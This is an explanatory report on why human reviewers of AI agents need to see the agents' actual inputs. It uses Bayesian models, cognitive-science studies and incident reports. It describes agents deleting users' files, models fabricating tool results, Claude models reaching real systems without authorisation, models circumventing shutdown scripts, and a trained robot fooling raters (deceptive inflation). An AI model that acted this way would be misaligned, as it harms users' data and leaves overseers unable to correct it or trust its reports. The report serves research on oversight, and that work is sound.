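# Showing Human Reviewers What an AI Agent Observed

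## What an agent observes and what its reviewers usually see

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, using the result of each action to choose the next. Some agents play video games, while others operate a web browser, write and run code, or manage files on a computer. People review agents' behaviour to train them, approve their work or find out why something went wrong. These reviewers usually work from a record of what the agent did, such as where it clicked, which commands it ran and what it produced. The input the agent acted on is often missing from that record, or kept in a log that few people open. But the same action can be sensible or reckless depending on what the agent observed before taking it.

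### A deleted folder

In an invented example, an animation studio keeps its files on a shared computer whose disk is almost full, and an employee asks an agent to free some space. The agent runs a command that lists folders by size and sees a 60-gigabyte folder near the top, named "cache_old" and last modified three months ago. The agent deletes it, checks that the disk now has 60 gigabytes free, and reports that it has removed an unused cache. But a colleague's program had been reading from the folder all night, and it crashes and loses the night's work.

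Similar cases have occurred in practice. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, published in August 2026, reports that the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Anthropic's Claude for a script to delete the temporary files agents leave behind. The main difficulty was avoiding files still in use. Guillemot lost 700 gigabytes of his own data in a test of the script.

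### State, observation, action

The *state*, written $s_t$, is everything true of the agent's surroundings at step $t$, whether or not anyone sees it. For an agent that operates a computer, the state includes application memory, files, databases, network conditions and hidden parts of the operating system, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026). The *observation*, $o_t$, is the exact input the agent receives at that step, as pixels, text or sensor readings. The *action*, $a_t$, is what the agent does next. A *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in current agents it is usually a neural network.

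Researchers commonly describe this arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting without seeing the whole state. In the version that *Lost in Recovery* (2026) gives for computer-using agents, each state consists of an observed part and a hidden part. A function $\Omega$ picks out the observed part, so that $o_t = \Omega(s_t)$, and the policy chooses an action from the history of observations and actions so far:

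$$\pi(a_t \mid o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$$

That expression does not include the state itself. If a folder listing looks the same whether or not a program has the folder open, the two states give the agent the same history, and no policy can treat them differently at that step. To tell them apart, the agent must first take an action whose result differs between them, such as querying the system for open files.

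A *trajectory* is the ordered record of an agent's observations, actions and any written reasoning during a run. For web agents, *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) stores each step as an observation, a piece of reasoning, an action and the page's address. The paper uses $s$ for a step, but in this report $s$ always means the state. One of the paper's recorded observations begins with a numbered list of page elements, including a link with no title, an empty container and a text box. A person looking at the same page would have seen the rendered website instead of this list.

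Observations vary considerably between agents. The agent in *HybridCUA* (2026) receives the current screenshot and the text output of its last command. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes an agent that receives only screenshots. Many agents read an *accessibility tree*, a structured text description of a screen or web page, either alongside a screenshot or instead of one. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that an agent working on a desktop received a screenshot of it.

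### What reviewers get to look at

A *reviewer*, in what follows, is a person who judges an agent's behaviour. For the studio's agent, five kinds of material might be available.

| Material | What it contains in the deleted-folder case |
|---|---|
| Final result | 60 gigabytes of free space; the folder is gone |
| Action log | A listing command, a deletion, a check of free space |
| Self-report (the agent's own written account) | A statement that the agent removed an unused cache |
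| The screen as a person would see it | Perhaps a window in which the colleague's program is visibly running |
| The input the agent received | The exact text of the listing, with any warning it held |

*Action-only review* means reviewing what an agent did without seeing what it observed. Adding the agent's self-report does not fix this, because the report may also be wrong about the input. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model, look up values with a tool that never returned anything usable. When the tool's reply had the status "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of the model's answers either stated a value anyway or gave a made-up reason for withholding one. When the reply had an error status, none did. A reviewer cannot tell an invented bank balance from a real one without seeing the tool's reply.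 Self-reports can also be true but nearly useless. A Tom's Hardware headline from August 2026, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, gives the agent's response as "Sorry, typo"; the agent had mistaken the user's home directory for a temporary backup.

Products offer several partial substitutes for the agent's input, which Zhang and colleagues review for web agents. Written summaries may not match what the agent did. Links to source pages open without the agent's filters and sorting, so the user sees a different list of results. Full logs include everything, so the user has to sort through steps that don't help with checking the answer. In 96 trajectories that the researchers labelled by hand, the agent took an average of 12.26 steps, of which only 3.09 mattered for that check.

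Software developers seem to get by largely without seeing what the agent observed. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These users reviewed plans, code changes, test results and summaries. They seldom watched action logs or reasoning while the agent worked, and one remarked, "I don't care what it does in between." The agent had written much of what they read, sometimes including the tests. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 worked for the researchers' employer. The participants also mostly gave their agents short tasks, which makes it easier to skip reviewing the intermediate steps.

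### Delivered, used, believed

Having the agent's input doesn't settle every question a reviewer may have. For any piece of information, the reviewer can ask whether it reached the agent (*delivered*), whether it affected the action (*used*) and whether the agent took it to be true (*believed*). Here, "believed" means that the agent's reasoning and later behaviour are consistent with the information being true. It makes no claim about whether the agent has an inner life.

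The folder deletion could involve a failure of delivery, use or belief. If the listing gave only names, sizes and dates, the fact that a program had the folder open was part of the state but never reached the agent. In a second version, the listing included a lock file, a small file by which a program marks a folder as in use, but the agent would have deleted the folder with or without that line. The information was delivered but not used. In a third version, the deletion command stops with a message that the folder is in use. The agent attributes the message to a program that crashed long ago and repeats the command with an option that forces the deletion. It used the message, since the message changed the command, but did not believe it. All three versions free the same amount of space and may produce the same self-report. The action log would show the forced deletion, but it would be identical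 for a missing warning and an ignored one.

Agents often receive information that they don't use. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments where agents were working. In one set of everyday digital tasks, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b received documentation for a command that would return the full solution in 97.54% of runs, but called the command in only 0.53%. The researchers counted an agent as having acted on a solution if any of its commands referred to it. This measure does not distinguish an agent that overlooked the documentation from one that read it and treated using the command as cheating. In either case, a fact's presence in the input is weak evidence that it affected what the agent did.

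An agent can believe something without acting on it, and it can also believe something without evidence. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was about to give every user of a computer access to a set of files. It wrote that the command was insecure, named a safer one, and ran the insecure one. By every sign it believed its own warning, but it did not act on it. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes a coding assistant that tried to create a folder, failed, and reportedly carried on as if the folder existed. When it then moved the user's files, it overwrote all but one of them.

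Delivery is easier to establish than use or belief, provided that someone kept the input. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) saved the full input at the step where an agent had to sort a table by a column called "Company eye" and chose "Company" instead. That input contained enough to show that the request was impossible. To establish use, someone has to change the input and see whether the action changes, and belief can only be inferred.

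### Four jobs

Reviewers need different things from the record. A person who *rates behaviour for training* scores a run, or picks the better of two, and training then makes the preferred behaviour more likely. The rater has to judge whether the agent chose well. If the studio's agent gets a high score because 60 gigabytes are now free, training also reinforces the deletion that freed them.

*Approving work* is a narrower task, usually done in a hurry, in which a person decides whether to accept a result or let the next step go ahead. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It applied the right filter and sorted by price, but it searched in Highland Park, a different city. The user who has to act on the answer needs to know which city the agent searched much more than what its motives were.

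An *auditor* looks for tendencies across many runs. Shayegani and colleagues built 90 desktop tasks with a trap in each, and checked in every run whether the agent showed an intention to go ahead regardless and whether it completed the harmful action. Two of the smaller models showed the intention in well over 80% of tasks but completed the action in only about a fifth, which the researchers attributed to a lack of skill.

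When harm has already occurred, someone has to *investigate the incident* and decide what caused it, including what the agent had reason to think and whether the fault lay in its aims, its information or its surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Reviewers cannot tell from the actions alone whether a model meant to break into real systems or thought they were part of an exercise. There can also be too many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million for similar cases, and used Claude to read transcripts after a first scan had flagged 9.2 million.

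### Three mismatches

What the reviewer sees can differ from what the agent observed in three ways.

The reviewer may see *more* than the agent did. Whoever investigates the studio's lost night of work knows from the start that the folder was in use, and can easily blame the agent for ignoring a fact it never had. An audit can give reviewers extra knowledge by design. In the study by Shayegani and colleagues, the human annotators had a written explanation of the trap in each task. Sometimes it is fair to judge the agent using this extra knowledge. One of the study's tasks asks the agent to run a script that tidies a directory. The directory holds two scripts, and agents often picked one by its name, without opening either, and deleted every file. Those agents didn't know what the script would do because they hadn't read it.

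The reviewer may see less than the agent did, as in all reviews based only on an agent's actions. A warning in the listing would count heavily against the studio's agent, but a reviewer with only the action log would never learn of it. A reviewer who did know of the warning would have to use probability to judge how much it should shift the verdict between a bad aim and an honest mistake.

Or the reviewer may see *the same thing in another form*. *ProSoftArena* (2026) presents a single screen to agents in three ways: as pixels, as an accessibility tree, and as a picture with numbered marks on the elements an agent can act on. Small grey text that a person would overlook in the screenshot is as prominent as any other line in the tree, and a photograph that a person understands at a glance may appear in the tree only as an unlabelled image. Any *rendering* (a conversion of the agent's observations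 into something a person can look at or read) carries some of this risk. One run can involve all three mismatches, even at the same step.

Showing reviewers the observations could close these gaps, but experiments are needed to establish whether it improves their judgement of intent, mistakes and unsafe behaviour. The effect may differ between the three. A small result from Shayegani and colleagues suggests this, though it comes from automated judges rather than people. They gave a language model the reasoning and actions from 48 runs, with and without the accessibility tree at each step, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators who had seen screenshots. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, adding the tree raised agreement on whether the agent had completed the harmful action from 85.4% to 93.8%, a difference of four runs. Agreement on whether the agent had shown a bad intention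 was 93.8% with or without it. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, agreement rose by three runs on each question.

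## Telling a bad aim from a mistake

A person reviewing the studio's agent after the lost night of work will want to know why it deleted the folder. If the agent knew that a colleague's program was using the folder and deleted it anyway, it has an aim that its owners cannot accept. If it thought the folder was an old cache, it made a mistake that better information might have prevented.

### One action, two explanations

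An agent's choice depends on what it wants and on what it takes to be true, and the action reveals only a combination of the two. Suppose that deleting the folder is worth one unit to the agent if nobody is using it, and costs $L$ units if somebody is. If the agent puts the probability that the folder is in use at $p$, it does best to delete whenever

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,L < 1.$$

A considerate but misinformed agent might give a colleague's lost work 50 times the weight of the free space, and put the odds that the folder is in use at 1 to 100. The left-hand side is then 0.5, so the agent deletes the folder. A callous but well-informed agent might put the odds at 100 to 1 and give the lost work a weight of 0.005. The left-hand side is again 0.5, so this agent deletes the folder too. Watching more deletions of the same kind would not help a reviewer distinguish the two agents, because they would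 make the same choice every time.

Reviewers can narrow down $p$ if they know what the agent observed. If the listing contained a lock file, it is hard to believe that the agent estimated odds of 1 to 100, and more likely that it gave little weight to the colleague's work. But a considerate agent could easily have arrived at those odds if the listing gave only names, sizes and dates.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of recovering an agent's aims from its behaviour. It infers a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from that function and produces behaviour. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, quote Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of the problem, in which the observer needs measurements of the agent's behaviour, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model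 of its environment. Reviewers who see only the agent's actions lack the sensory inputs. Most of the methods that followed Russell's proposal also did without them, by assuming that the agent could see the entire state of its environment.

### Bayes' rule with and without the observations

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an aim after the reviewer has seen some evidence. Let $g$ stand for a possible aim, $P(g)$ for its probability before the run, and $\pi_g$ for the policy of an agent with that aim. For a reviewer who has the observations and actions up to step $t$,

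$$P(g \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t}) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{k=0}^{t}\pi_g(a_k \mid o_{0:k}, a_{0:k-1}).$$

For each possible aim $g$, the reviewer estimates how likely an agent with that aim would have been to take each action after the input it received, multiplies these probabilities together, and compares the products. The full calculation also includes the probability of each observation the environment returned, but this is the same for every aim and cancels out as long as the agent's aim affects the environment only through its actions.

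A reviewer who sees only the actions has to average over all the inputs the agent might have received:

$$P(g \mid a_{0:t}) \;\propto\; P(g)\sum_{o_{0:t}}\prod_{k=0}^{t}P(o_k \mid o_{0:k-1}, a_{0:k-1})\;\pi_g(a_k \mid o_{0:k}, a_{0:k-1}).$$

If an action would be damning after one input and innocent after another, a reviewer who can't see the input gives it a middling score. The reviewer is then moderately suspicious of every agent that takes the action, even when seeing the input would have settled the matter.

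The state does not appear in the first formula, so once the reviewer has everything the agent received, learning whether the folder was really in use gives the reviewer no further evidence about the agent's aim. Research on hindsight shows that reviewers find this hard to accept in practice.

### The deleted folder in numbers

Some invented figures show how much the observations can matter. Suppose that 5% of agents in the studio's position have a harmful aim, and that such an agent deletes the folder with probability 0.9 whatever it has read. A benign agent deletes it with probability 0.02 if it knows the folder is in use and 0.5 if it does not. The listing carries a warning with probability 0.5. Assume for now that a benign agent always takes in a warning it receives. The expected counts in 2,000 runs are as follows.

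| Agent's aim | Runs | Deletions after a warning | Deletions without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 45 | 45 |
| Benign | 1,900 | 19 | 475 |

Harmful agents made 90 of the 584 deletions, so if a reviewer sees only that the agent deleted the folder, the probability of a harmful aim is about 15%. If the log also shows that a warning reached the agent, the probability rises to about 70%, because harmful agents made 45 of those 64 deletions. If the log shows that no warning arrived, the probability falls to about 9% (45 of 520).

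Reading the log would usually make the reviewer less suspicious of the agent. Suspicion would fall from 15% to 9% for the 520 of 584 deletions that came without a warning, and rise to 70% for the other 64. Most of the log's value here therefore lies in clearing agents that had no bad aim, rather than in catching those that did.

The 70% figure assumes that agents take in every warning delivered to them. Suppose instead that they miss one in five, and that a benign agent that misses the warning behaves as if it had never received one. Of the 950 benign agents that were sent a warning, 190 miss it, and 95 of those delete the folder. About 15 more delete it despite having taken in the warning. Harmful agents then account for 45 of about 155 deletions, so the probability of a harmful aim falls from 70% to about 29%.

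So a log showing that the agent received a warning does not prove that the agent knew what it said. With these figures, a harmful aim is no longer the more likely explanation once as few as about 6% of warnings go unused. The real rate for a given agent could be much higher, since the agents in the study by Engländer and colleagues rarely acted on solutions they were shown. A reviewer who wants to rely on the 70% therefore needs separate evidence that the agent used the warning.

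The result also depends on the assumed share of agents with a harmful aim. If that share were only 1%, deletion after a delivered warning that always got through would raise the probability of a harmful aim to 31%, so most agents that deleted the folder after a warning would still be benign. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this share for most deployed agents. The comparison between aims is more robust than the final percentage. Under the original assumptions, deletion after a warning is 45 times as likely from a harmful agent as from a benign one, compared with only 1.8 times for deletion without a warning.

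In the example, it is also a matter of luck whether the agent sees the warning, but agents partly choose what they observe. A careful agent might query the system for open files before deleting anything, and an agent that preferred not to know could skip the query. The formula for the full trajectory covers this because skipping the query is an action with its own likelihood under each aim. A reviewer who looks only at the input just before the deletion would miss that action.

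### How people infer aims and beliefs

People make these inferences without doing any arithmetic. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, showed 43 people videos of two learning agents, one cleaning up dirt without breaking furniture and the other pushing an object to a target. They sorted the viewers' 832 statements into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. Viewers talked about what the agents knew as well as what they wanted, though they saw only the agents' movements.

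*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested how closely such judgements follow Bayes' rule. In its main example, a student leaves an office to find lunch. The student can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides a second parking space. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People watching this conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

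The researchers' model treats the student as a rational agent with a limited view and works backwards from the path, an approach known as inverse planning. For a single action, with $s$ for the state, $o$ for what the agent sees, $b_0$ and $b_1$ for its beliefs before and after seeing it, and $g$ for what it wants, the model uses

$$P(b_0, b_1, g, o, s \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid b_1, g)\;P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\;P(o \mid s)\;P(b_0, g, s).$$

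From right to left, the factors cover what the observer assumed beforehand, what the agent would see in a given state, what it would then believe, and what it would do as a result. With a record of the agent's observations, the reviewer knows $o$ instead of guessing it, but still has to infer the agent's belief and aim. The same gap between what the agent was given and what it knew lowered 70% to 29% in the folder example.

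In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 short animations and rated how much the agent liked each truck and what it had expected to find in the hidden space. The display marked the area the agent could see at every step. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with people's average ratings of desire and 0.78 with their ratings of belief, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Baker and colleagues also tested a version that assumed the agent always knew the true state. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the desire ratings but −0.02 with the belief ratings, so people did not assume the agent knew everything they could see. Small changes in the layout of the scene also shifted people's belief ratings but barely affected their desire ratings.

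The second experiment hid the food carts from viewers, but the agent could see any cart in its line of sight. The 176 viewers judged where each of three carts stood from the agent's path, and the model's correlation with their answers was again 0.91. They could work out what the agent had seen because the researchers had told them which food it preferred and that it would keep searching until it found the best open cart. A reviewer of an AI agent seldom has such a guarantee, and a reviewer who is still trying to judge the agent's aim cannot also use that aim to work out what it saw.

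These correlations measure agreement between people and a model, so they do not show that people judge real agents correctly. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others act rationally even when those others do not. The experiments had no group that watched the same animations without the marked field of view, so they cannot show how much the marking helped.

### The same path with different explanations

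*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies observers who do not know whether the agent is well informed. Its model allows for false beliefs and for temptation, in which an agent abandons a plan when something more immediately attractive comes close. In one example, a person heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The same chain has another branch nearer to where the person started.

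The researchers told 120 participants, across two versions of the scene, that the person knew the area, and showed them earlier trips to the café. These participants rated explanations based on temptation highest. Another 31 people saw nearly the same path but not the earlier trips, and weren't told what the person knew. They wrote their own explanations, and more of these cited ignorance of the nearer branch or a simple preference for the second one than cited temptation. The two groups differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. But the results do fit the model, which also ranked ignorance and preference above temptation without the assumption that the person was well informed.

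In a third experiment, 50 people saw three trips, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. Slightly more than half of them (54%) thought the person preferred the café, although counting choices alone would suggest a preference for doughnuts. The model's probability for a café preference was 59%. The human result has a margin of error of seven points and is close to an even split. Evans and colleagues conclude that a few actions are often consistent with more than one set of preferences, and that people recognise this and offer several explanations.

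### When observers cannot see what the agent sees

The people in those studies judged cartoon figures whose movements the researchers had designed. *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2018) instead used an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent moved around a field containing two apples and two pears, saw through a forward-facing camera, and followed either a policy for reaching apples or one for reaching pears. Observers watched from a fixed position and could see only the middle of the field. The paper's model, PublicSelf, uses the agent's own observations to estimate what an observer will think the agent is trying to do.

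Eleven students watched six episodes frame by frame and moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was that the agent wanted an apple. The researchers left out two of them, who had guessed the agent's aim from where it happened to start, despite instructions that the starting position was random. The episodes came in three kinds:

- In the *simple* episodes, the agent soon found its target and went straight to it. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the students' answers.
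- In the *blind* episodes, the agent headed for something outside the observers' view. The model predicted that observers would stay at even odds.
- In the *misleading* episodes, the agent approached one kind of fruit and then turned away. The correlation fell to 0.46.

In one blind episode, three students decided that the agent was probably after a pear. One explained that an apple was already visible in the middle of the field, so two of the three remaining fruits had to be pears. The reasoning was sound, but the agent was following its apple policy and heading for the other apple, which it could see but the students could not. A single frame from the agent's camera might have corrected the error, but thinking more carefully about the visible scene would not have.

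During the misleading episodes, some students gasped when the agent changed direction, and reported that it seemed not to have noticed a pear or to have lost sight of it. They attributed the odd movement to a failure of perception, though they could not see what the agent had perceived. Others became unsure that it had either aim. The students filled in the missing observations for themselves, and did so differently, but the experiment was too small to show how common each reaction would be, and no group saw the agent's camera feed for comparison.

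### Why a full record can still leave doubt

A full record of an agent's observations and actions narrows the set of possible aims but doesn't reduce it to one. Choi and Kim explain that infinitely many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, if the reward is always zero, every behaviour is optimal because none is better than any other. Any method of inferring the reward function therefore needs another rule for choosing among the candidates. Choi and Kim's method prefers reward functions that have few non-zero entries and make the observed policy better than its alternatives by a wide margin.

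They tested the method on five standard problems in which the agent cannot see the whole state. They first gave the method the expert agent's complete policy. In four problems, an agent trained on the recovered reward function did as well as the expert. In the fifth, which involves a rover collecting rock samples, the trained agent scored 13.42 points less than the expert. They then replaced the policy with 2,000 sampled runs of actions and observations, and tested three methods for using them. Two of the three matched the expert on the four easier problems and came fairly close on the rover problem.

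Matching the expert's performance did not require recovering its aims. In a problem called Heaven/Hell, the agent doesn't know at first which of two places is heaven, and must visit a priest to find out. The true reward function gives a point for reaching heaven and takes one away for reaching hell. The recovered one gives a point for each move along the expert's route, including the detour to the priest. Both produce the same behaviour in that maze, but the recovered one rewards the detour for its own sake rather than for the information it provides. If somebody moved the priest or put up a sign, agents with these two reward functions could behave differently. A reviewer could make the same mistake about an agent that opens a confidential file, by assuming it was interested in the contents when it was only checking something.

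Varying the circumstances helps reviewers tell a bad aim from a mistake. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses between two options, weighing one type of mistake against the other. It proves that an observer can identify this trade-off more easily when the decisions are more uncertain, even if the decision-maker is not perfectly rational. Clear-cut cases reveal little because almost any trade-off leads to the same choice. Suppose the studio's agent deletes folders that have a 5% chance of being in use and leaves those with a 10% chance. By the inequality above, it must count a colleague's lost work as between 9 and 19 times as important as the space. To work this out, the reviewer has to know the chances from the agent's position, which again requires seeing its observations.

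### When the reviewer knows more than the agent did

An investigator usually starts with the outcome, which the agent could not have known when it acted. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) divide the relevant information into three classes: what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. Recording an agent's observations lets the investigator see some of what only the agent knew, but the investigator still knows the outcome and anything else the agent did not know.

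Knowing the outcome can distort a judgement in two ways. The first is *hindsight bias*, in which an event seems to have been more predictable once it has happened. In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, which Baron and Hershey summarise, people read about a situation, learned how it ended, and estimated what probability others who did not know the ending would have given it. Their estimates were higher than the ones uninformed people actually gave.

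In the deleted-folder case, hindsight could make a reviewer too confident that there was a warning. If the reviewer puts the chance of a warning at 90% instead of 50%, the probability of a harmful aim given the deletion alone rises from 15% to 41% without any new evidence. If the log shows that no warning arrived, that probability drops to 9%, whatever chance the reviewer had assumed.

The second distortion is *outcome bias*, in which people judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived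 and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of comparisons, the unsuccessful one higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in the rest.

Each student had rated both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would have made the effect look smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 online participants and a preregistered plan, but did not have everyone rate both versions. They also found that outcomes affected the ratings. Baron and Hershey report that the participants they asked thought outcomes should not count, so telling reviewers to ignore the outcome may not be enough.

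Baron and Hershey argue that when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result may be a reasonable sign that the danger was visible beforehand. Reviewers who see only the agent's actions are in that position, so for them the lost night of work does count slightly against the agent. Reviewers with a complete record of the agent's input no longer have that justification, but they may still use the outcome out of habit. Both studies used stories about human decision-makers, and reviewers might treat an AI agent more harshly or more leniently. One precaution is to have reviewers judge the decision from the log before they learn how it turned out.

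### A language model that would not shut down

A dispute over apparent shutdown resistance centred on what the models had read. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message said that the next use of the command would shut the model down. Some models got round the shutdown and carried on with the problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of runs. To someone who saw only the actions, a model that disables a shutdown script would look as if it were trying to survive.

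The models had also read an instruction to complete the maths problems, which shutting down would prevent. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment to find out whether this conflict explained the behaviour. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately ran the shutdown command. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 7% of 1,000 runs with the original instructions, and in 84% when told in advance to allow a shutdown. The team then read the model's written reasoning. In the runs where it still failed to comply, the reasoning kept returning to the unfinished task and often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

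So the team rewrote the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, including the maths problems, and that the model should go on running the command. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when the message added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which should have triggered any strong drive to survive. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs under each version. In another test, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time without the rewritten instructions.

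The re-examination greatly weakened the case for a survival drive in this setting. Resistance is good evidence of such a drive only if a model without one would rarely resist. Under the original instructions, a model aiming only to finish its assigned task might resist most of the time. The team got the idea for this explanation from reading the models' input, then tested it by changing the input. They took the results as a sign of accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended and that follows from unclear instructions.

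The team did not rule out a mild preference for staying on, because the environment was too sensitive to measure one. A model that recognised that avoiding shutdown would serve its task, but gave more weight to a direct order, would also pass all of these tests. The three models did not include Grok 4, which resisted shutdown most in the original study. When Schlatter and colleagues told models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they added that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, and 2% when they said it took priority over any other instruction.

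Thorstad argues that these findings give little support to the claim that future systems would resist shutdown when the result could be a catastrophe. The maths task involved no significant harm, and the evidence came from one study of one task. Most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified came from a single model, and still clearer wording might have removed that too. Whether the earlier instructions were ambiguous is partly a matter of judgement. Many people would think it clear enough to tell a model in advance to allow a shutdown, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply at once in 16% of the runs where it had been told this. A reviewer with the full text of the instructions would still have had to decide how a well-meaning model would read them.

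## What goes wrong when reviewers see less than the agent

A reviewer who misjudges a finished run can correct the verdict later, but if training uses the verdict, the agent learns the mistake. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, from work with DeepMind on training agents from people's choices. A rater watched two short video clips of an agent and picked the one closer to the goal. The system inferred a reward function that explained the rater's choices, and reinforcement learning trained the agent to score well on it. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

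Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp items but learned to hold its hand in front of an item, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. In comparisons, raters chose the movements that looked like a grasp, and training made those movements more frequent. The robot did not need to know anything about cameras or raters to learn this. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the raters judge depth.

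### From a partial view to a rating

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this kind of failure in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is the general name for training on people's judgements, and developers also use it for language models.

In the model, a run passes through a sequence of states $\vec{s} = s_0, \ldots, s_T$. Each sequence has a true value $G(\vec{s})$, the total reward the reviewer would give it with full knowledge. The reviewer sees only a view $v = V(\vec{s})$, such as a log or a video, and different runs can produce the same view. (The paper calls the view an "observation", a word that elsewhere here means the agent's input.) The reviewer then forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid v)$, which gives a probability to each run that might lie behind the view, and values the view at the average:

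$$\bar{G}(v) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid v)\, G(\vec{s}).$$

When comparing two views, the reviewer prefers $v$ to $v'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\bar{G}(v) - \bar{G}(v'))}}.$$

Under this rule, called Boltzmann rationality, reviewers often choose wrongly between options of similar value, but rarely when the values are far apart. A larger $\beta$ means fewer errors.

Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the reviewer had seen the states. Given unlimited comparisons, it assigns each run the value of its view, $G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \bar{G}(V(\vec{s}))$. Training then favours the policy $\pi$ with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, whereas the reviewer would want the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$.

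### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run's overestimation error is $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and its underestimation error is $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. A bar marks the average over a policy's runs. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Reviewers overestimate it by more, and it gets better ratings.
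- A policy shows *overjustification* if $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Reviewers underestimate it by less, but it is truly worse.

The paper illustrates overjustification with a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

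The main theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same view. Let $\pi^*$ be a truly best policy that does not get the best ratings, and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ a best-rated policy that is not truly best. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. This follows from the identity

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

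Since $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher rating and a lower true value than $\pi^*$, its left-hand side is larger. So its overestimation error must be larger (deceptive inflation) or its underestimation error must be smaller (overjustification). Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality: a worse policy can get the top rating only if the reviewer's errors favour it over the better policy by at least the difference in their true values.

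Neither definition includes intention, despite the word "deceptive". A reviewer who finds deceptive inflation has found a fault in the ratings, but would still have to infer the agent's aim from its observations and actions.

### A software installation in numbers

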